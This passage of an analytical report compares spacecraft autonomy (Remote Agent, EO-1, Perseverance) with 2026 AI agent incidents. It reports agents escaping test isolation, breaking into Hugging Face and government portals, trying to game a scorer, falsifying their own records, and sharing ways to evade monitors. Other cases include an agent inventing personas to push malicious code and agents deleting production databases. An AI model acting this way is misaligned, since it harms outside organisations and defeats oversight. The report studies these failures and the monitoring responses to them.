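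Of the more than 3,400 test runs, 32 (about 1%) used the three more realistic platforms. The engineers could justify running so few there because Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with the flight software on every platform. If it responded correctly to a simulated failure message on a workstation, it should respond the same way on the spacecraft. This reasoning is sound for the content of messages but weaker for their timing, which differs between computers.

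The published bug counts differ. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, report that the team found and fixed 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months through tests on the simpler platforms. Nayak and colleagues give more than 800 in six months, and Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports in two years, some of them only reminders or requests for changes. Developers often fixed bugs without filing a report, which could explain part of the difference. The counts therefore can't show how many bugs remained, but by any of them, testing found many.

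From January 1999, the team no longer fixed every bug it found. Each fix changed software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and there was no longer time to repeat them all. A board of senior members voted on each change and rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. When the board rejected a fix, the team could restrict the flight scenario to avoid the bug.

The planner caused the most problems late in testing. Its testers had assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. In March, the mission's managers limited engine use and told the team not to switch off the camera, so the engineers compressed a six-day scenario into two days. With less slack in the schedule, the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan.

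The team chose tests that covered every pair of settings, but some failures depended on three settings at once. If three settings can each take ten values, for example, there are 1,000 combinations, and 100 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values but only a tenth of the three-way combinations. One real failure depended on how long the engine took to start, how long a turn took and when the next session of navigation pictures began. To compensate, engineers worked out by hand the 25 moments in the two-day scenario when the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at or around them. They found two more bugs and estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times. They wrote a procedure for such a failure and flew the software.

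### The flight

Deep Space 1 entered safe mode on 6 May 1999 for a reason unrelated to Remote Agent, and the recovery took about a week. Managers reserved another week for an upcoming asteroid encounter, so the team skipped a 12-hour trial meant to build confidence and went straight to the two-day scenario. Remote Agent took control just after 11 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May, and its engineers watched it around the clock.

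The planner's search soon took a different path from the one in ground tests, which alarmed the team. The cause was a file of asteroid targets that differed between the spacecraft and the test equipment. The plan was correct, though Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort resembled the objections of autonomy's critics. The engineers then simulated a camera stuck in the "on" position, and the software made a new plan around it.

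At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, about 20 hours into the experiment, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as expected. Its executive had frozen. Everything else was working, so fault protection probably had nothing to react to. The team stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete.

In JPL's 1999 press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, Nicola Muscettola of NASA's Ames Research Center credits Remote Agent with supplying a list of possible reasons for the bug. The engineers' technical accounts give it a smaller role. The engineers used Remote Agent's telemetry to rule out some explanations and sent the executive low-level commands to get more data, and by late afternoon they had found the fault in the code themselves.

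### How two tasks came to wait for each other

The executive ran many tasks at once, and the tasks signaled each other through events. Each event had a counter that went up with every signal. One task repeated these steps:

1. Compare the event's counter with the value stored last time.
2. If they match, nothing new has happened, so sleep until the next signal.
3. Store the counter's current value, signal the other task and start again.

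The comparison was there because a signal wakes a task only if that task is already asleep. If a signal arrives while the task is busy, the counter still goes up, so the task detects the signal at the next comparison.

Suppose the stored value and the counter are both 7. The first task compares them, finds no change and is about to go to sleep when the computer switches to the other task, which sends its signal. The signal raises the counter to 8 but wakes nothing, because the first task isn't asleep yet. The computer then switches back, and the first task goes to sleep without repeating the comparison. Only another signal can wake it, but the other task won't send one until it receives a signal from the first, so each waits for the other indefinitely.

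Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which task acts first, and they call the standstill a deadlock. The usual remedy is to make the comparison and the decision to sleep a single step that the computer cannot interrupt, but the programmers had left it out here.

### Why 300 hours of tests did not reveal it

The fault had not appeared once in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's equipment. That sounds like a lot for a two-day experiment, but it was too little to rule out a freeze. As with a drone that has not yet crashed, a fault that stays hidden for T hours of testing could still strike at a rate of up to about 3/T per hour. In a mission lasting t hours, the chance of the fault could then be as high as

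1 − e^(−3t/T).

With T = 300 and t = 48, the result is 38%. To lower it to 1%, the team would have needed about 14,400 hours of failure-free testing, or 20 months of continuous running on shared equipment.

Even that calculation assumes that the test equipment and the spacecraft behave alike. Havelund and colleagues explain that the order in which a computer switches between tasks is very sensitive to the computer's environment, including what else is running. An order that almost never occurred on the ground may have been much more likely in flight, and running the same tests for longer would not have changed that.

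### The check that had found the same mistake

Two years earlier, in April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues at Ames had found the same pattern in another part of the executive when they examined its core with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker works from a simplified description of a program instead of running it, and works out every situation the description allows, whatever order the tasks run in. If one of those situations breaks a rule the engineers have written down, the checker prints the steps that lead to it.

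Model checking is useful because the steps of concurrent tasks can occur in many orders. Two tasks with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. An ordinary test run follows only one of them, and the tester doesn't choose which. Many orders lead to the same situation, so a model checker can cover them all without going through each separately. The 1997 models had between 3,000 and 200,000 situations, and SPIN searched each model in at most 20 seconds.

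The group wrote down two rules. A task had to release everything it had reserved before it ended, and the executive had to stop any task that relied on a condition, such as the camera being on, if that condition failed. From SPIN's results, the group found five errors, four of them caused by the order in which tasks ran. In one, a monitoring task compared the event counters, found nothing new and went to sleep just after a fault occurred, so it missed the fault.

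To make the search possible, the group had reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. The model included only a few tasks and left out nearly everything except the operations they used to reserve conditions. The group did not prove that this simplification preserved every error, so a clean result would not have shown that the real program had none. All the errors in the model were also in the real code. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, far longer than checking it.

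The 1997 check could not have caught the error that froze the executive in flight, because the programmers wrote that part of the code after the check ended. The group's job was to evaluate the method, and it had neither the mandate nor the resources to check the whole executive. But its report described this kind of mistake and how to fix it, so searching the new code for the same pattern might have found the error.

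After the flight, the group spent a weekend trying to find the fault without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modeled those lines and found the deadlock by Sunday morning. But the group already knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and members recognized the pattern from 1997. The exercise is therefore better evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly than that it would have found this fault in a large program nobody suspected.

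### The second run

The engineers wrote a correction on Tuesday and then, in about ten hours overnight, designed and tested a six-hour scenario to meet the remaining 30% of the objectives. The mission's managers accepted the new scenario but refused to send the correction to the spacecraft, because the team had not tested it enough. Based on the ground tests, they thought the freeze was very unlikely to happen again in six hours.

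The ground tests were a poor guide because they had not revealed the fault behind the first freeze. If one freeze in 20 hours was typical in flight, a six-hour run had about a one in four chance of another. However, a single freeze is very thin evidence for a rate, and the correction carried its own risks. The team also prepared a procedure for reaching most of the objectives if the executive froze again, so the managers' choice to run without the correction was reasonable.

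The run on Friday, 21 May met the remaining objectives, but it had a new problem. A message about the ion engine's state was lost on its way to Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's record no longer matched the engine's actual state. The mismatch did no harm, but nine months later Bernard and colleagues still did not know why the message had disappeared. They had known beforehand that lost messages could make Remote Agent's records inaccurate, but had judged the remedy, repeating each reading at intervals, to be outside the scope of an experiment.

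The team reported meeting 100% of its objectives. Most of these were to demonstrate abilities, such as making a new plan after a failure. Engineers simulated the failures by feeding the software false readings. Meeting every objective showed that the abilities worked in flight, but 35 hours of operation with two unplanned faults is little evidence of the software's reliability.

### Whether the experiment set autonomy back

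Nayak and colleagues believed that Remote Agent had made NASA more willing to use highly autonomous systems on its missions. Garret, one of Remote Agent's developers, came to the opposite view. In *The Remote Agent Experiment* (2012), the summary of a talk at Google, he calls it a technological success but a "political disaster", and the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since. Neither side was neutral, since Nayak's team wrote within weeks of the flight and wanted its software adopted, while Garret had long since left NASA. The summary also offers no evidence of how managers made their decisions.

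Garret's claim is too broad in any case. From 2003 NASA ran planning software on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite that photographs the Earth's surface. The software, part of the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, analysed images on board for events such as floods and volcanic eruptions, and scheduled new pictures without waiting for instructions from the ground. Garret's claim is more accurate for probes to other planets. According to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), NASA's Mars rover Perseverance received planning software in late 2023, which raised its scientific productivity by more than 10%. The software makes scheduling decisions on the spot to save time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). It arrived more than 24 years after Remote Agent. Garret may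 be right that the experiment caused some of that delay, but cost and limited onboard computing power could also have contributed.

### Layers of checks on Earth Observing-1

*Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, describes how JPL tried to make the new software on the EO-1 satellite safe. A planner scheduled activities, an execution program turned them into commands, and the satellite's original flight software carried the commands out. Each layer checked what it received from the one above. The flight software could refuse a dangerous command from any source, and a separate gateway let the ground team block the new software's commands or shut it down.

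Specialists in each part of the satellite listed what could harm it, and the team then added every safeguard it could with reasonable effort, at as many levels as possible. One of the cameras, for example, could overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes. Operators checked that each command to turn it on was followed by a command to turn it off, and the planner scheduled the two together. If the camera still stayed on too long, the execution program turned it off, and if that failed, the flight software turned it off.

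The team describes four anomalies in detail from 2004 and 2005:

- In April 2004 a bug in the flight software's timekeeping made a successful image-processing step look like a failure. The planner had already committed to the next step, but the execution program blocked it. The planner then removed a later step itself.
- In July 2004 the execution program refused to switch on a radio transmitter because its voltage reading was wrong. The reading only becomes valid once the transmitter is on. Operators sent the pictures down by hand, and the program correctly refused to delete the pictures it had not transmitted.
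- In January 2005 operators made an unscheduled contact and turned on the transmitter. This conflicted with the planner's schedule, so the planner deleted the next planned contact and never restored it.
- In February 2005 the computer was busy and the execution program did not register that a camera cover had closed, so it sent the command to close the cover again.

In all four cases the software did too little or repeated a harmless command, without endangering the satellite. The layers were not fully independent, however, because the planner and the execution program relied on the same record of the satellite's condition. One wrong entry could cause errors in both, as it did in April 2004. Only the flight software had separate checks. Tran and colleagues suggest comparing several readings before the software treats a step as failed.

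Testing missed the July fault because the ground equipment had no transmitter, and its simulated voltage always showed the value for "on". DART's simulator had similarly assumed a perfect GPS receiver. Incorrect models of the satellite were the most common cause of anomalies, and the team blames many of them on the lack of realistic test equipment. The team fixed the July and January faults by removing the rule that caused each one. That was reasonable for rules that were wrong or too strict, but a team that removes a rule after each false alarm can remove one it will need later.

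The January anomaly is the most concerning for unsupervised operation because the software canceled an opportunity for people to communicate with the satellite. They could still reach it without relying on the software, as they had done that same day.

### The rover drives that an AI model planned

In December 2025 JPL used generative AI to plan two drives for Perseverance. Human planners normally study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart, for the rover to follow. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models did this work for the drives of 8 and 10 December, using orbital images and slope data. The rover drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second.

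The model ran on Earth, so people could inspect the whole route before the rover moved. JPL's engineers first ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands were compatible with its flight software. They also reviewed the route themselves and, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, made only minor changes. Pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not received, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor. The rover's drivers divided that part of the route more finely than the model had.

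JPL's announcement describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", which is hard to reconcile with that change. Anthropic had an incentive to emphasize its model's part, so its account of the drivers' corrections is probably reliable. Sand traps are a serious hazard for rovers. Spirit, an earlier rover, drove into sand in 2009 and never got out.

Perseverance's own navigation software, not the model, steered the rover, building a map from its cameras and picking a safe path between waypoints. The software already had a long record on Mars, and *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that it has driven most of the rover's journey. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a visualization tool that lets the drivers see afterwards why the rover chose one path over another. A bad waypoint would have had to get past the simulation, the drivers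 and the rover's own obstacle avoidance. Sand is harder for obstacle avoidance to handle, because it can look flat and still not support a wheel.

Two successful drives are almost no evidence of how often the model's routes would fail without review. Even if half its routes were bad, it would plan two good ones in a row a quarter of the time. A better measure would be how many of its waypoints the drivers had to move and how many of those changes prevented trouble, but neither JPL nor Anthropic has published those numbers.

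The engineers estimate that using the model will halve route-planning time. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, expects such tools to help rovers handle drives of a kilometer or more with less work for their operators. Longer routes give the drivers more ground to check against the pictures, so if they keep reviewing all of it, checking will take up a growing share of their remaining work.

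## What AI agents have done when left to run

JPL's engineers simulated and reviewed the routes an AI model had planned for Perseverance before the rover drove them. People who use AI agents can also review each action, but many choose not to, and some companies run far more agents than their staff could keep track of. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each published an account of agents that attacked real organizations or people during tests.

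### How closely people watch agents

Anthropic found that its own staff intervened in Claude Code's work less often between August and December 2025, falling from 5.4 to 3.3 times per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because the agent made fewer mistakes or because they had stopped looking for them. The higher success rate suggests the first explanation, but Anthropic did not measure how closely staff were watching.

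Claude Code seldom stops to ask permission. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to request approval before an action.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample of customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is a share of single actions, and one agent can take hundreds. If every action had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of n actions would include at least one with probability

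1 − 0.992^n.

If irreversible actions occurred at random, about 33% of 50-action runs and 80% of 200-action runs would include at least one. In practice, they probably cluster in agents whose job is to send messages or move money, so many long runs may have none. Still, the low share of irreversible actions is a poor guide to how many runs include one.

Anthropic concluded that people give agents less freedom than the models can handle. Claude Code seldom worked for an hour without stopping, whereas METR, a research organization that tests AI models, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic grants that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR measures the difficulty of a task rather than the model's running time. A bigger problem is that METR's figure covers only whether a model finishes its task,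 not whether it stays within the limits its operators intended. In the incidents of 2026, agents failed by going beyond those limits.

Anthropic's figures cover single sessions and single actions, so they do not show how many agents one person or company runs at once. An Anthropic study with data up to April 2026 put average use at 20 hours a week per Claude Code user. Developers' own tests can involve far more agents than anyone could follow. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that experiments OpenAI started on 8 July 2026 launched tens of thousands of agents.

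### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, the agent deleted the application's live database without asking him, although he was supervising it and had told it to make no more changes. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began to separate the database an agent works on from the live one.

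Many users could have an accident like this, in which one person's agent makes a mistake that a backup can repair. Nobody publishes how often such accidents happen. People know about Lemkin's case because he posted about it as it unfolded.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The experiments of July 2026 used ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a flaw in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. It had also left out safeguards that its customers' agents have, to measure the models' full ability. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have no solution.

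Other agents had broken through both kinds of isolation weeks earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first left a message for others on 12 May, and agents had reached the internet by 26 May. An internal team noticed both at about that time, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize how significant the messages were. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

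On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server they were using to communicate. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Within a day or so, agents had found new routes. OpenAI had noticed the agents and could have stopped them, but like SOHO's controllers it resumed work before it understood what had gone wrong.

From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

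OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to its agents, which were taking control of part of the company's research network. On 20 July the staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in, nine days after it began and almost eight weeks after the internal team had first noticed the behavior.

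Hugging Face had nothing to do with the assigned tasks. The agents were mostly stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. They had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. Either way, the attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained.

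Agents often recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board when it began soon joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That may describe its reasoning fairly, but Hugging Face still had to deal with an intrusion.

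The evidence is unusually detailed, but it has gaps. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editing. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

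In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of some of their own actions. The investigators found only small cases, but they could have missed larger ones. NEAR's investigators lost evidence when a recorder switched off, whereas here the agents under investigation had altered some of the evidence.

OpenAI already had software that might have caught the agents sooner. Its chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning a model writes while it works and flag signs of misbehavior. OpenAI used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that may be optimistic because it improved its monitoring of this kind of behavior with hindsight from the incident. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since the staff who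 investigated the alert of 27 June let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI could undo much of the damage to its own systems. It removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and rebuilt the compromised servers. Copying data is harder to reverse. One agent put rows from a private Hugging Face dataset into a public one, and deleting the public rows would not remove any copies that other people had downloaded.

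Agents also seem to have left messages for each other on a public website. Fortune (2026) describes a report by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki. The group says AI agents made more than 15,000 edits there over roughly two months, sharing ways to cheat and to avoid human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The researchers identify the agents as OpenAI's, and about half the accounts had names that referred to the company. Anyone can choose such a name, but OpenAI's own investigation also found agents leaving notes on outside services.

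### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had entered the real systems of three organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The models' task was to find a flag on another machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic's prompt told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment. The models therefore mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise, at least at first. Neither company was monitoring the logs as the tests ran.

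Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target's. In four runs it took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In each run its reasoning eventually recognized that the system was real, but it did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used.
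- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real and ended the attack.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description fits the research model best, since it acted on false information and stopped when it found out. It fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because that model continued after its own reasoning had identified a real company. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 also went too far, whatever it believed about its surroundings. The company is cautiously hopeful that newer models respond better, because only the research model, the latest of the three, stopped. But each model faced a different scenario, which could also explain the difference.

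The earliest case dates to April, and Anthropic did not find it until late July. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third. The package was public for about an hour before the registry's security system removed it. For up to three months, the owners of the stolen passwords did not know they needed to change them.

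### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs.

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had also given the agents internet access to download tools, but had not told them to use it only for that. The table gives the results by model. AISI does not list the nine runs for Mythos 5 or the figures for the other five models, but they follow from its totals.

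| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and other material for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity, so the nine runs are closer to one long episode than to nine separate failures. If the runs had been independent, the true share for Mythos 5 would probably lie between 11% and 35%, but the real uncertainty is wider than that range.

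Mistakes in the test also made misbehavior more likely. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended limits. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the error only partly explains the misbehavior.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer, who was not part of the test and did not know about it, refused the code.

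AISI had no system monitoring the test as it ran. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its machines, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. They later worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert.

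Anthropic's review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate is some 1,900 times lower than AISI's 10 in 122, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted runs that ended in a break-in, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI deliberately gave all its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic searched every run in which a model could have obtained it, and many of those models may never have found a connection.

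OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face incident also show that the setup matters. Its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI ran them with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. None of these figures is a rate for an ordinary customer's agent with its safeguards on, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is outside its test.

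### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model entered a non-public statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The model was searching for answers during an OpenAI evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI learned of the access in August while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. It told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access, by emailing a publicly available address.

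Nobody could have stopped the agent at the time, because neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew what it was doing. OpenAI says the agent reached no personal health records or sensitive data, so there was probably little to undo apart from the damage to public trust. But the portal's owner had not detected the intrusion, which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called "not super-sophisticated". Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had waited to disclose the breach because it wanted to understand the facts better. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

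OpenAI responded slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that show delays and worries in Canberra too.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. One case is little evidence that the new monitoring is reliable. If that hack happened shortly before the notice, OpenAI's added precautions had sped up detection but had not prevented the access.

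The number of known incidents has grown as companies have searched their records. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. It is using its own models to review tests back to November 2025, which involves about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar access to Australian government sites.

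Each company is searching its own records with its own methods, so a difference between their totals may reflect how they searched as well as how their agents behaved. Developers that have not searched their records have no total to publish.

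## How closely AI agents resemble the three precedents

In 2026 agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted for days or months before anyone noticed, which seems similar to how probes operate out of contact and drones operate without a link. The table compares agents with the three precedents on eight features. "Close" means that agents share the feature and fail in much the same way. "Partial" means that the resemblance holds only under some conditions, and "none" means that agents work differently or lack the feature. Each cell names the case or record that the mark is based on. The marks are judgments, and some would have been different if based on another case.

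| Feature | Spacecraft | Military drones | Mine trucks and dozers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone intervene in time? | Partial: Cassini's fuel-tank valve | Partial: the Predator crew of January 2016 | Close: the Wilpinjong dozer |
| Is there a safe state? | Close: Cassini, on the way to Saturn and in orbit | None: the Predator that flew until its fuel ran out | Partial: Jimblebar's trucks, which slid when they stopped |
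| Is the fallback independent of what it guards? | Close: DART's collision avoidance | Close: the Nogales Predator B | Partial: trucks that stop when the network fails |
| Is the operating envelope specified? | Close: Ingenuity's 72 flights | Partial: the outdated altitude stored at Nogales | Partial: the drill rig that crossed a line of cones |
| Does the machine pursue its goal beyond its scope? | None: Remote Agent's freeze | None: the Global Hawk taxi accident | None: the Wilpinjong dozer |
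| Do many copies share one flaw? | None: the two STEREO craft | Partial: the two Shadows | Partial: the two trucks that restarted in 2019 |
| Is exposure counted? | None: the database of 240 safe-mode entries | None: the Air Force's flight hours | Partial: Western Australia's 61 incidents |
| Who investigates? | Close: the NEAR board | Partial: the NTSB at Nogales | Partial: the Wilpinjong report |

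Spacecraft resemble AI agents most closely, matching in four of the table's eight rows, although nobody runs an AI agent from so far away that radio signals take an hour to arrive. None of the three machines matches AI agents on goals, and that difference also affects how far the other matches can be trusted.

### Whether anyone can intervene in time

Distance fixed the delay between Cassini and Earth, so JPL could plan around it. The delay for an agent depends on how fast it acts and how its users monitor it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the programming tool Cursor, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Someone watching the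 screen would have had at most 9 seconds to step in, compared with 14 at Wilpinjong. But the company could have required a person to approve deletions, whereas JPL had no way to shorten its delay.

On 20 September 2026 a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet through a flaw in how its network handled DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a responder began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the failure had led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. The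 Predator crew of January 2016 also watched a machine they had not stopped, but their controls were dead, whereas OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run much sooner.

OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system that gives every research job an identifier. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room before generating anything, and it refuses further requests from a job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is nearly four times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's target for issuing an alert as 30 minutes. Responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total response time.

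A problem has to be detected before anyone can respond to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Most of those services were probably not agents, so the share for agents could be quite different.

### Stopping an agent safely

Cassini is a better precedent than the drone for what happens when an AI agent stops. An idle agent doesn't lose altitude or burn fuel as a drone does, but whether it can safely pause depends on what it is doing, as it did for Cassini. An agent reading documents can stop at any moment, but one that stops after changing half of a company's files may leave them unusable.

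Stopping the model may not stop work that an agent has already started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a research process can keep running after Control Room has cut it off from the model. If an agent had already started a script to delete old files, the script could keep deleting them.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's backups sat on the same storage volume as its live data, at a hosting company called Railway. One command could delete a volume and its backups, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. This is a common-cause failure like the one in DART's collision avoidance, since the fallback depended on what it was meant to protect. Jason Lemkin could roll back his deleted database in 2025, but PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand. Crane, who had been using the agent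 at PocketOS, called its decision "deranged" but put more of the blame on the systems around it.

Control Room's design is closer to that of a haul truck, which stops when it loses the network. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), Control Room runs separately from the jobs it controls, and if it fails, the software denies all requests to the models. The drawback, which Jimblebar's trucks illustrate, is that an outage at Control Room would halt every connected job at once, including any that were partway through something they could not safely leave unfinished.

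### Limits that agents exceed

Ingenuity's success led its team to fly it over terrain its navigation was not built for, and people similarly give AI agents longer and less familiar tasks as the agents improve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests before release had not covered, so the company paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use. OpenAI concluded that tests should match real tasks in kind and length. That is hard to keep up because the tasks keep changing.

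The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. Its limits were not enforced, because its access token also worked on the live system. Similarly, the 2018 drill rig crossed the cones because the boundary on the ground differed from the one in the control system.

An AI agent can try anything its tools and permissions allow. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that a coding agent found that its credentials did not match and, instead of stopping to ask, tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. The Wilpinjong dozer also persisted, but it had only one way to reach its programmed position and did not look for another. Remote Agent failed by freezing, and it could write new plans only from activities its engineers had modeled.

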